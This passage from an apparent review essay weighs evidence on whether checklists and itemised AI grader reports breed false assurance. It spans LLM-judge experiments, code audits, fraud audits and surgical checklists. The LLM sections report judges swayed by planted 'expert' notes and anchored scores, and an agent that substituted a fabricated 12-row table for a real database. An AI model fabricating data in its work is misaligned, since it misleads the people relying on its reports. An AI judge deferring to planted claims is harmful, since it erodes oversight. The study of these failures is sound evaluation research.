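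The results of the 20-minute study are even harder to explain by the time and effort that checking takes. Participants were paid to check answers on camera, and they did, but they became more confident in wrong answers. Making checking easier can persuade people to look at the evidence, but these participants had already looked. They needed some reason to look for evidence against the answer as well as for it.

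### Showing both sides

One way to supply such a reason is to have the AI argue against itself. Three of these experiments tried it.

Si and colleagues showed one group two ChatGPT arguments about each claim, one that it was true and one that it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on those it got right. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, two reports arguing opposite sides caused no measurable over-reliance, but they also didn't help when the assistant was right. People with both reports scored 64.9% overall, slightly below people with no help. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

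In the first of Recchia and colleagues' studies, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems each, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. The arguments made no significant difference overall. People who had read them did better when the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

In all three experiments, opposing arguments reduced people's tendency to follow the AI by more than they improved overall accuracy. This is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than doubting a right one, as with a child's dose of medicine. In low-stakes work, the arguments would mostly waste the reviewer's time.

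### A table or a single mark

None of the experiments above changed only the format of a grader's report. To learn whether itemising itself creates false assurance, a researcher would have to give some people a table of verdicts and others a single overall mark, from the same grader on the same work.

The closest comparison is between two groups in Jain and colleagues' experiment. On sentences the assistant got wrong, showing the full set of claims, reasoning and verdicts reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 54%, while showing only the overall verdict reduced them by at most 29%. So a wrong verdict is probably more persuasive when it comes with reasons and verdicts on individual claims. But the fuller display also included quotations and much more text, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the division into claims. A table of passes without reasons might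 have an effect closer to that of the overall verdict alone.

A confidence score seems to increase over-reliance on an AI verdict. The overall verdict caused significant over-reliance when shown with a score but not when shown alone, although the difference is too small to be sure of. A total such as 6/6 might have a similar effect, but none of these experiments tested one, and unlike a confidence score, a total doesn't estimate the chance that the verdict is right.

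In the experiments with language models, the AI gave a wrong answer to the same question people had to answer, so their typical mistake was to accept it, which is an error of commission. A reader who misses the overdose in the fever answer makes an error of omission instead, and only the cockpit experiments tested for those. Jain and colleagues warned people that the assistant might leave out some of a sentence's claims, but they didn't measure how often people noticed when it did.

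A trial of report formats would therefore need sound answers as well as answers with planted errors, some that the report's items cover and some that they don't. It would also need a group that gets no report, because a table could easily help people more than a single mark does and still leave them worse at finding an overdose than if they had only read the answer.

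## Experiments with language models as reviewers

An itemised report often goes next to another language model. On Anthropic's platform, the grader's list of gaps goes back to the agent that did the work. In other systems, a cheap model checks the work first and passes its verdict to a stronger one. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounded but Not Immune* that this happens because agents leave records of their work that are too numerous, long and technical for people to grade.

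People sometimes accept a wrong verdict because checking it takes effort. A model can read a whole report in seconds and has no other work waiting, so it might accept fewer wrong verdicts. Three studies have tested this, with conflicting results.

### Claims of careful checking

In *Beyond Accuracy*, five models reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks built from real customer reviews. In one task, a user wanted an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The reviewing model saw four restaurants with their price tiers, seven excerpts from customer reviews, and the assistant's choice. That choice was Le Sel in the correct version and Chateau West in the flawed one. Chateau West was in a higher price tier, and a customer had complained about an $80 meal for two there.

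The researchers varied the account of checking that came with each recommendation. Some recommendations had no account, some had a four-step summary, and others had a longer account that declared each criterion satisfied in turn. The most elaborate account also claimed that the assistant had re-examined one particular criterion, which in the flawed recommendations was the one the restaurant failed. The longer accounts read much like a clean itemised report, except that they came from the assistant whose work was under review.

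Each model judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments. The table covers the half of the experiment in which the excerpts didn't identify the restaurant they described.

| Account of checking | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
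| Criterion by criterion | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, with a claim of re-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

With the assistant's claims, the models still caught nearly every planted error, and in 98% of those cases they named the criterion that the restaurant failed. But they also rejected much more correct work, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The researchers describe this as a shift in the decision threshold rather than a loss of ability, because the models could still tell good recommendations from bad ones but needed less evidence of an error to reject one.

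That explanation fits the numbers, but it rests on very few missed errors. The models missed about four of 285 flawed recommendations when there was no account of checking, and none when there was a detailed one. If they had missed four with the detailed account too, discrimination would have been 1.9 instead of 2.7. The models clearly became more suspicious, but they may also have become somewhat worse at telling good work from bad.

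The extra suspicion also leads to sound work being rejected. When half the work is flawed, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. In the office described earlier, where a fifth of the work is flawed, a missed error would have to do about 60 times as much harm.

Some of the suspicion was reasonable, such as when a reviewer couldn't tell which restaurant a complaint about prices concerned. Reviewers gave this kind of reason in about 60% of the wrong rejections. When the researchers labelled each excerpt with its restaurant, the reviewers never gave that reason, and the odds of rejecting correct work fell by about two-thirds.

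Even with labels, a more detailed account led three of the models to reject more correct work. Between no account and the most elaborate one, the rate of wrong rejections rose from 5% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B and from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the model treated a criterion as failed because no excerpt confirmed it. A long list of claims may lead to more rejections because it gives a model more claims to find unproven.

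Without labels, the rates of wrong rejection for the other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by only 8 and 11 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 19 tasks. The experiment can't show why, because both models come from Anthropic and also differ from the other three in size, training and whether the public can download them.

An operator could not always use a model's reported confidence to filter out wrong rejections. Qwen3-Next-80B's average reported confidence was 94% when it wrongly rejected correct work and 95% when it correctly accepted it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 66% and 80%.

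The main limit on the reassuring result about missed errors is that the models could see the evidence against each flawed recommendation. Each error also violated a criterion that the user had stated. The experiment therefore shows that a claim of careful checking doesn't make these models ignore evidence they can see, but it didn't test whether they would look for an error that was buried in a long document or that no criterion mentioned.

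### A note from an earlier reviewer

Brown and colleagues studied models acting as judges. Each judge received the full record of an agent's work and could run code, query databases and open files. The work came from five sets of tasks, including software repairs, database changes and web research. Automatic tests or other fixed checks supplied the correct verdicts.

Each judge first assessed each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one added sentence claiming that an expert had already screened the work and reached the opposite verdict. The table uses their published counts, which cover about 980 pieces of work per judge.

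| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% |

The most accurate judge was also the easiest to sway. The effect differed widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. The note led Qwen3-235B to reverse 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database work, but led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reverse only 10 of its 393 on software repairs.

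Some verdicts would probably have changed on a second run anyway. A weaker note, from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work, gives a rough check on this. It overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the firm note. Even if every change after the weak note was random, most of the firm note's effect would remain.

For a reader of clean reports, the important case is a false note that failed work was good. Such notes led the judges to pass some of the failures they had previously caught: 5% in the terminal tasks, 14% in the web research, 18% in the file tasks, 34% in the database tasks and 36% in the software repairs. False notes that good work was bad had a larger effect on every set except the software repairs.

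One database task shows how a note vouching for the work can affect a judge's score. The agent was supposed to analyse an existing company database with about 240,000 current salaries, but it made up a table of 12 rows and analysed that. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note saying the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 actions instead of 30 and gave a score of 95. It noted that the data looked like a sample but called this a minor concern.

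In 67% to 75% of the cases where the note misled the two Claude judges, however, they investigated properly instead of stopping early, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had moved to a new database but still failed the work out of deference to the expert. A panel of three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, classified the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain.

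The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more investigative steps, though this may be because harder cases require more steps.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a list of possible faults in work that had failed. It marked many more of them when a note said the faults were present than when a note asked it to check for them. Claims attributed to a human expert had about twice the effect of those attributed to an earlier AI judge, though the latter still had a substantial effect.

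A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts removed about 70% of the harmful changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also about 60% of the helpful ones. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing exactly what kind of note the judge would see.

### Assurances and alarms about code

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) compared how models treat false assurances and false alarms, which correspond to wrong passes and wrong fails in an itemised report. The models audited C and C++ functions for security flaws using notes from static analysis software, which inspects code without running it.

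The study used 916 pairs of real functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Liu and Gao gave the model false assurances, which were notes that a safety check missing from the vulnerable version was present, and false alarms, which were notes that a check present in the repaired version was missing. They compared both with true notes about the same operations, so that only the notes' correctness differed.

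The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Contrary to expectation, false alarms increased the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, because they directed it to the right line, where it found the check.

Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. In four of them, false assurances significantly reduced detection of real flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's 11 model configurations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On a fresh set of functions, false assurances reduced detection by only 6 points for deepseek-chat, which could be chance, and by 11 points for qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected on the first set.

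The models' answers suggest why the two kinds of note differ. During an ordinary audit, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, by a conservative count. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was wrong when asked to check it, but it often didn't check during an ordinary audit.

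Of the three studies, this one comes closest to showing a reader who becomes less careful after seeing a pass. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the analysis as exact for the function's own code. That description made it somewhat reasonable for the model to rely on such notes, although it also covered the alarms.

Deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% when the claims were checked in a separate request and the auditor was then shown which ones the code contradicted. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could have been chance. An instruction to treat the assurances as claims to verify initially raised detection by 18 points, but on new functions the gain shrank to about 7 points and was no longer significant.

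In a small preliminary test, Deepseek-chat judged both versions of a function correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When the notes became a checklist, it got only five or six pairs right, because it declared more functions safe once it had dealt with every item. Thirty pairs are too few to establish much, but the result fits the concern that a model will stop looking when it finishes the list and miss errors that no item covers.

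### Why the effects point in different directions

Claims that checks had been done made reviewers harsher in the restaurant tasks. A false note swayed the tool-using judges more when it condemned the work than when it praised it, but the code auditors trusted praise more than criticism. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain these mixed results.

One factor is how easy it was to see that a claim was false. In the restaurant tasks, a price tier or a single review could be enough. A code auditor can refute a false alarm by finding one line of code, but it has to establish that no such line exists to refute a false assurance. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that monitors cryptocurrency payments, described in *Who Makes the Decision?*. The system's AI judge followed a planted risk score when the facts about a transaction were anonymous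 numbers, whereas stronger models decided correctly when the facts were explicit.

Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Claude judges often found the decisive evidence and then overruled it. The source of the claim probably matters too. The restaurant reviewers read an assistant's account of its own diligence and were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong. The other models received conclusions from a supposed expert or a supposedly exact tool. An account of the process gives a reviewer more steps to doubt than an outside verdict, which it can simply adopt.

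An outside verdict can affect a model's ratings even when no argument supports it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, told eight models that a text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a low score. The scores were random, but seven of the eight models lowered their ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings by 0.7 on a five-point scale, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would have made the models more lenient.

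Process and outcome aren't fully separated in these studies, because the detailed restaurant accounts also included claims that each criterion was satisfied. None of the studies gave reviewers the same claim from both the author of the work and an independent grader. But an itemised report usually comes from a separate grader and consists of conclusions, so I think it resembles the expert's note and the analyser's assurances more than the assistant's account. The finding that models still catch nearly every error may therefore be the least applicable to clean reports.

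Differences between models also matter, but they aren't fixed traits. A model that already rejects almost everything has little room to become harsher, which may be why false notes barely affected one of Liu and Gao's auditors, kimi-k2.6. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the steadiest reviewers of restaurant recommendations but the most easily swayed of the judges with tools, so a company that had tested it only on the restaurant tasks could have overestimated its reliability as a judge with tools.

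## Experiments with checklists in auditing, code review and surgery

A list may draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. Psychologists tested this idea in the 1970s with a diagram of reasons a car won't start.

### Noticing what is missing

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use it to estimate how likely a failure is. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) removed whole branches from such a diagram to test whether people would allow for the missing types of failure.

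The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems". Some students saw this tree, while others saw a version with only three of the six named branches plus "all other problems". Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

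Someone who allowed for the missing branches would add their share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results, along with those of professional car mechanics who did the same task. In the table, the expected figure is the total share that people with the full tree assigned to the missing branches and "all other problems". The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how much of the missing branches' share people moved to "all other problems".

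| Group with a shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other problems", expected | "All other problems", actual | Missing share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Students shifted most of the omitted causes' share of failures to the branches they could still see. Those who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of failures, while those who saw the first shortened tree blamed it for 43%. In a second study, leaving causes off the tree also lowered people's estimates of how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason.

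The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students were. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics recovered 41% of the missing share and students with the same tree recovered 16%, though the groups were too small to be sure of the difference. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, supports the milder reading. People who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still didn't fully adjust for what was missing.

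An error of this size would matter to the reader of a clean report. Suppose a rubric covers 53% of serious errors but its reader thinks it covers 86%, the same gap as for the students with the first shortened tree. With the other values from the office example, she would estimate the risk after a clean report at 8%, when it is about 14%.

The expected figures need caution because they are other people's guesses rather than garage records. Seeing a branch called "mischief" in the full tree may lead people to overestimate vandalism. If so, the full tree was misleading too, and the people with the shortened tree missed less than the table suggests.

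In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three explanations for the effect: availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that people don't think of causes they can't see. The ambiguity explanation is that people put a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as counting a faulty starter motor as battery trouble, and so haven't overlooked it. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. A reader could trust a rubric in the same way, particularly if she believes that an expert wrote it.

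### Auditors looking for fraud

The students and mechanics only had to estimate what the diagram left out, whereas auditors have to find it, and a dishonest manager may be hiding it from them.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors the details of a real fraud that had led to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The auditors rated the risk of fraud and planned the audit. Some had a standard checklist of risk factors, arranged under the headings of an American auditing standard on fraud, and others had no checklist. Some had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures, and others designed their own. The researchers compared each plan with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

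Auditors with the risk checklist rated the risk lower than those without it, which was a worse assessment because the company had committed fraud. Auditors with the standard programme designed less effective procedures for finding the fraud. They could have made up for this by calling in a fraud specialist, but they were no more willing to do so than auditors without the programme.

An earlier experiment by Karen Pincus (1989) had a similar result. Auditors who filled in a questionnaire about "red flags", the warning signs of fraud, considered a wider range of signs than auditors who had no questionnaire. But when the case involved fraud, the auditors with the questionnaire were worse at recognising it.

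The usual explanation is that a checklist lets auditors look for listed signs of fraud instead of working out how the managers of this particular company could inflate its profits and what traces that would leave. Each sign they don't find then reassures them, even if the fraud in question would never have produced it.

Asare and Wright conclude that auditors need more "strategic reasoning", or working out what an opponent would do, when the risk of fraud is high. Standard procedures are weak against an opponent because managers who have been through several audits know what the auditors will test. Training a model on a rubric can create a similar problem even if nobody intends to cheat.

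Dilution could also explain the lower risk ratings. Two alarming answers may look less alarming among twenty harmless ones, much as a weighted average can hide one fatal failure. Asare and Wright's results fit either explanation. If dilution is the cause, cutting the irrelevant items should help, but if the list has replaced the auditor's own questions, even a short one could do harm.

The checklist may have made auditors less suspicious of every company, in which case neither explanation is needed. All 69 auditors saw a fraudulent company, so the experiment can't show whether they needed more evidence before suspecting fraud or were worse at telling honest accounts from dishonest ones. Lower suspicion doesn't explain the weaker audit plans as easily, because an auditor who has a ready-made programme and writes a poor plan has failed at the search itself.

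Auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher didn't plan more effective procedures, although they were more eager to consult a specialist. A reviewer who feels uneasy about a clean report may likewise not know where to look, and her most useful step may be to pass the work to someone who does.

### Code reviewers with and without a list

Most checklists both tell people to look for a kind of fault and list faults of that kind. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, separated these two kinds of help in an experiment with 150 software developers, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience.

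Each developer reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered new users of a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws in it. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

One group simply reviewed the code. The researchers asked a second group to look for security flaws and defined the term for them. A third group had the same instruction and a checklist of 22 questions to answer with yes, no or irrelevant. The fourth had the instruction and a checklist of seven questions, all relevant to this code. Both checklists contained items that pointed to the planted flaws, and the software warned people who tried to finish with items unanswered.

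| Help given | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item list | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item list | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(Braz and colleagues print 61% for the last figure, but their count is 28 of 41 developers, which is 68%.)

Developers given only the instruction to focus on security found 54% of the flaws they could have found, compared with 12% for those without it. The paper's headline result, that developers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a flaw, is a ratio of odds. Their chance of finding a flaw was between four and five times as high.

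People found 51% of the flaws with the long checklist, 57% with the short one and 54% with the instruction alone, so neither checklist gave a measurable benefit. This suggests that dilution by irrelevant items wasn't the only reason the long list didn't help.

However, the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. After adjustment for differences between the developers, the results are compatible with the short list having any effect from cutting the odds of finding the MD5 flaw by more than half to making them about four times as high.

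The experiment also does not show that a checklist is useless to reviewers who have no instruction, because no group had a checklist alone. A list of security questions would probably have prompted reviewers to think about security even without the instruction. If so, an office that introduced a checklist and saw its reviewers find many more flaws might credit the individual items, when a one-sentence instruction to look for security flaws would have worked as well.

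The developers' explanations help show why a relevant checklist item can fail. Several who missed MD5 blamed a lack of knowledge. One had thought about the algorithm during the review and decided it was a good choice. Asking whether the encryption is strong directs such a reviewer to the right line of code, but the reviewer answers yes. An AI grader that doesn't know the right dose has the same problem. Two security engineers who tried the task before the experiment read the code first and then the checklist, and pointed out both flaws.

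Eight of the 76 developers with a list said it had made them recheck the code for the password flaw, and one noticed the data in the log only after reading the relevant item. Thirty-two found the list helpful. But ten said they could have found the flaws without it, and others read it after finishing the review or ignored it.

This result resembles the failure of the AI-written checklists that Recchia and colleagues tested, but poor items are a less likely explanation here. The researchers adapted this checklist from one by OWASP, a foundation that promotes software security, and the two engineers commented on every item.

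Some of the developers given no instruction had concentrated on making the code readable. Three said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one assumed that somebody else would do a separate security assessment. A clean report could encourage that assumption, since it is evidence that some assessment has already taken place.

Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 never finished, and those who stayed may have been unusually diligent. Everyone reviewed code with the same two flaws and nobody reviewed sound code, so the results don't show how many false alarms the instruction caused. Both flaws were also on the lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether a checklist makes people worse at finding flaws that it leaves out.

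Other research on programmers also finds that telling them to consider security helps, but its results on checklists are mixed. In a study by Naiakshina and colleagues, described by Braz and colleagues, 40 students wrote code to store passwords. None of the 20 who were not told about security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were told achieved some level of security. In one experiment on checklists, students who used one found more defects and raised half as many false alarms. Another study with students found no significant difference, and neither did two studies that compared checklists with unstructured reading of software requirements.

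### Surgical teams in an emergency

The strongest experimental evidence for checklists comes from simulated surgery. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested 17 teams from three Boston-area hospitals on 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, severe bleeding and a dangerous allergic reaction. These emergencies are common across a large hospital, but any one nurse or doctor rarely faces them.

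Each team managed a randomly chosen half of its emergencies with a set of checklists and the rest from memory. Three physicians then watched video of the sessions and recorded whether the team had completed each of 47 key steps drawn from medical guidelines (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024, *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*).

Teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. Adjusted for hospital, type of emergency, practice and fatigue, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 28% of the risk without one (95% confidence interval 18% to 42%). All 17 teams did better with the checklists. Afterwards, 97% of participants agreed that they would want the checklists used if they were the patient.

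Because each team worked under both conditions, a few strong teams can't explain the difference. The physicians scored video of what people did, so the results don't rely on forms, which may record steps nobody carried out. The physicians could presumably see when checklists were in use, and this may have influenced their scores. But Gawande and colleagues had another physician, who didn't know the study's design or hypothesis, review a random 15% of the data.

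Hoffman, in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*, gives examples of what went wrong without the cards. One team lost more than ten minutes before it could electrically pace a patient's slow heartbeat, because it had chosen too low a setting. Another gave too little fluid to a patient with a severe allergic reaction. The cards listed actions, medicines and doses, so teams that had them didn't need to remember numbers during an emergency.

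The trial's main limitation is the simulator, since real patients might differ from simulated ones in ways that matter. Few surgeons volunteered, and in most sessions someone else played the surgeon. Some participants also began with a checklist and put it down as the crisis went on. Gawande and colleagues therefore warn that leaving checklists in an operating theatre may not be enough to get people to use them, and recommend training.

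More importantly for rubrics, the trial didn't measure whether teams became slower to notice problems outside the accepted guidelines for these emergencies. Both the cards and the score drew on those guidelines, so the trial measured how well teams carried out the kind of steps listed on the cards. Scoring teams this way is reasonable for these emergencies because the guidelines contain most of what saves the patient, but no such list exists for medical advice in general.

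A checklist can improve compliance with some of its steps more than others. The same research programme introduced a checklist for operations involving shunts, which are tubes that drain fluid from the brain. Staff followed 71% of the recommended practices before the checklist and 82% afterwards. Most of the improvement was in practices meant to prevent infection, and compliance with those meant to prevent mechanical failure of the shunt did not change significantly. This was a before-and-after comparison at two hospitals, so something other than the checklist may have contributed.

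### Remembering steps and searching for faults

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate two tasks. The first is remembering known steps, as a surgical team must when treating a cardiac arrest. The steps are limited in number, experts agree on most of them, and a missing one is usually easy to recognise. The main danger is that people under stress will forget a step they know, which a checklist is very good at preventing.

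Fraud can take many forms, and no checklist can name them all. Even when an item points to the right place, as with MD5, the reviewer may not know enough to recognise the fault. Working through the list may also leave auditors less time for their own questions.

A checklist can also support a search by suggesting causes. Two of the 12 crisis checklists were for patients whose blood pressure or oxygen had fallen for an unknown reason, and the cards had a section headed "Have we considered?". This works best when the likely causes are few and well understood, and when users treat the items as suggestions and don't stop searching just because they have reached the end of the list.

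When an AI grader checks whether the work contains something it should, the task resembles remembering steps. A hospital's discharge letter ought to state the patient's allergies, current medicines and next appointment. A grader can check for each of these without much insight, and a tired doctor could easily leave one out. The surgical trial gives good reason to expect an itemised check to help with such a letter. Mahmoud and colleagues found in their sample that many items in current rubrics are of this kind.

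Grading resembles the auditor's task when the grader has to decide whether anything in the work is seriously wrong. The discharge letter could list every medicine but give a dangerous dose of one, or recommend a drug that the patient's kidneys can't tolerate. Grading the fever answer also involves both tasks, checking that it includes the six items in the criteria and finding the overdose.

Once someone has found a fault, a check for it can be added to the list. After one overdose, the rubric's author could add "Compare the dose with 15 mg per kilogram of body weight", so that the grader has to do a sum instead of noticing something odd. The crisis cards take the same approach by printing doses. The developers' checklist could likewise have named MD5 as a broken algorithm instead of leaving them to judge it for themselves. Checklists improve this way, but each new item protects only against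 a fault that somebody has already found by other means.

The experiments also differ from AI grading in who does the checking. The surgical teams used the cards to guide their own actions, and the code reviewers answered the questions themselves, whereas the reader of a clean report receives a list the grader has already completed and can accept every verdict without opening the work. A closer equivalent in AI grading would be to give the rubric to the model or person who writes the answer, or to a reviewer who has to fill it in from the work.

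## Field studies and case reports: completed forms compared with the work done

Outside simulators, hospitals usually rely on surgical teams to record their own checklist use on a form. Researchers have compared such forms with what people did in operating theatres and emergency departments. In payment security, researchers have ordered certificates for a website to which they had deliberately added security flaws, which is similar to testing an AI grader with planted errors.

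The best-known of these forms is the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. It is for every operation, unlike the crisis cards in the Boston simulations, which were for emergencies. The team goes through it before the anaesthetic ("sign-in"), before the first cut ("time-out") and before the patient leaves the room ("sign-out"). Some items are checks, such as confirming the patient's identity, and others are meant to get the team talking to each other, such as introducing themselves.

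### Ticks and video in one operating theatre

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items and appeared only on a computer screen, where one nurse ticked items off for the whole team. Three researchers noted from the recordings which items somebody said aloud at the right stage of the operation.

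The records showed 89% of the items as done, and the video showed 47%. The gap varied greatly from item to item.

| Item | Ticked in the record | Spoken at the right time on video |
|---|---|---|
| Team members introduce themselves | 96% | 7% |
| Patient is in the correct position | 96% | 0% |
| Pulse oximeter works | 80% | 2% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 100% | 42% |
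| Known allergies | 89% | 82% |
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 87% | 100% |

(The figures for the count leave out operations without a sign-out.)

The 47% understates how much safety work the teams did, because a check made silently or early counted as missed. Staff tested the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but almost never told the others. They counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they finished closing the wound. For those two items, staff did the checks they ticked, but not how or when the form specified. The timing can still matter, since an early count can't detect a sponge that goes missing afterwards.

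That defence is weaker for items that consist of talking. Introductions have to be spoken, yet 43 records had a tick for them and only three videos showed any. Some teams may have met before the patient arrived, but that wouldn't have told a newcomer who was who at the time-out. Nine operations had no sign-out at the right time on video, but only three records lacked one, so at least six records included a sign-out that the cameras didn't capture.

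A more basic problem is that, on some items, a tick gave almost no information about whether the team had discussed the risk, because discussion was about as common without a tick as with one. The risk that a patient will inhale the contents of the stomach was ticked in 31 records and discussed on 30 videos, but often not for the same operations. The published rate of agreement implies that teams discussed this risk in 21 of the 31 operations with a tick (68%) and in 9 of the 14 without one (64%). For airway problems, the figures are 11 of 32 (34%) and 4 of 13 (31%).

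One possible reason, given the pattern of ticks, is that nurses ticked items in blocks. In 31 of the 45 records, 12 of the 15 sign-in items and all eight time-out items always had a tick. In the other 14, five sign-in items never had one. The study doesn't show how nurses filled in the screen, but if they did tick in blocks, a long row of ticks recorded one decision, much as an AI grader's row of passes can repeat one impression.

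The study covered one theatre, mostly planned operations, and only daytime hours. Staff had agreed to the recording, which could have made them more careful than usual, though the cameras had been there for nearly a year.

### Observers and audits at other hospitals

The Colorado study has a larger sample but a looser comparison. Over 90% of the hospitals that replied to a survey said they had introduced the state's version of the checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, then arranged for staff at ten hospitals to observe 854 operations without the surgical teams' knowledge. The observers were theatre staff with no part in the operation, so their presence wouldn't arouse suspicion.

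Before the first cut, the teams verified the patient and the procedure in 95% to 99% of cases and the site in 91% of the cases where it was relevant. They addressed the prevention of blood clots in 65%, the anaesthetist's concerns in 39%, introductions in 30%, expected blood loss in 19% and the length of the operation in 16%. Compliance was worse for the section of the list that comes before the anaesthetic. Teams went through its items for fewer than half of the patients, and three hospitals completed it at most 5% of the time.

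These results show that an outsider who knows only that a hospital uses the checklist can conclude little about whether its teams complete any particular item. They don't reveal false records, because a hospital that says it has introduced a checklist hasn't claimed that every team completes every item.

The teams were most reliable on the checks that prevent an operation on the wrong patient or body part. Biffl and colleagues find some of the omissions understandable, since expected blood loss may seem irrelevant to a routine hernia repair and people who work together every day don't need introductions. But they argue that the list is supposed to make speaking up a habit, which it can't do if teams use it only when they expect trouble. Their study didn't measure patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the omissions did harm.

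Biffl and colleagues also summarise studies that are more like the Copenhagen comparison. At five British hospitals, administrative audits put use of the checklist at 95%. Researchers who watched 294 operations there saw active participation in 73% and heard the team share all the information in 55%. In another study, the pre-incision phase was recorded as complete every time, but staff had skipped most of its items or not carried them out as intended. The strict scoring in Copenhagen is therefore not the only reason for the gap between records and practice.

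Some of the gap comes from how hospitals count. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) reports an average compliance rate of 91% for 8,622 operations at twelve Swiss hospitals. A section of the checklist counted as applied if staff had completed at least one item in it. When the researchers left out sections that hospitals had labelled "partially applied", the average fell to 81%. Staff applied all three sections in only 79% of operations, even when partially applied sections were counted. The hospitals collected these figures themselves, without outside checks. Fridrich and colleagues warn that looking only at high compliance rates can create a "false sense of safety".

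In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022) found the checklist in 93% of 103 patients' charts in Vienna, but only 22% had a tick for every item. They thought it highly unlikely that staff had ticked boxes for checks they hadn't made. The Copenhagen video suggests that this is too trusting, although the Viennese teams used a paper form that someone read aloud, which may have made the ticks more accurate. A reader could at least ask about the gaps in the Viennese forms, whereas a Danish record with every box ticked had no gaps to ask about.

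### Whether completed checklists save lives

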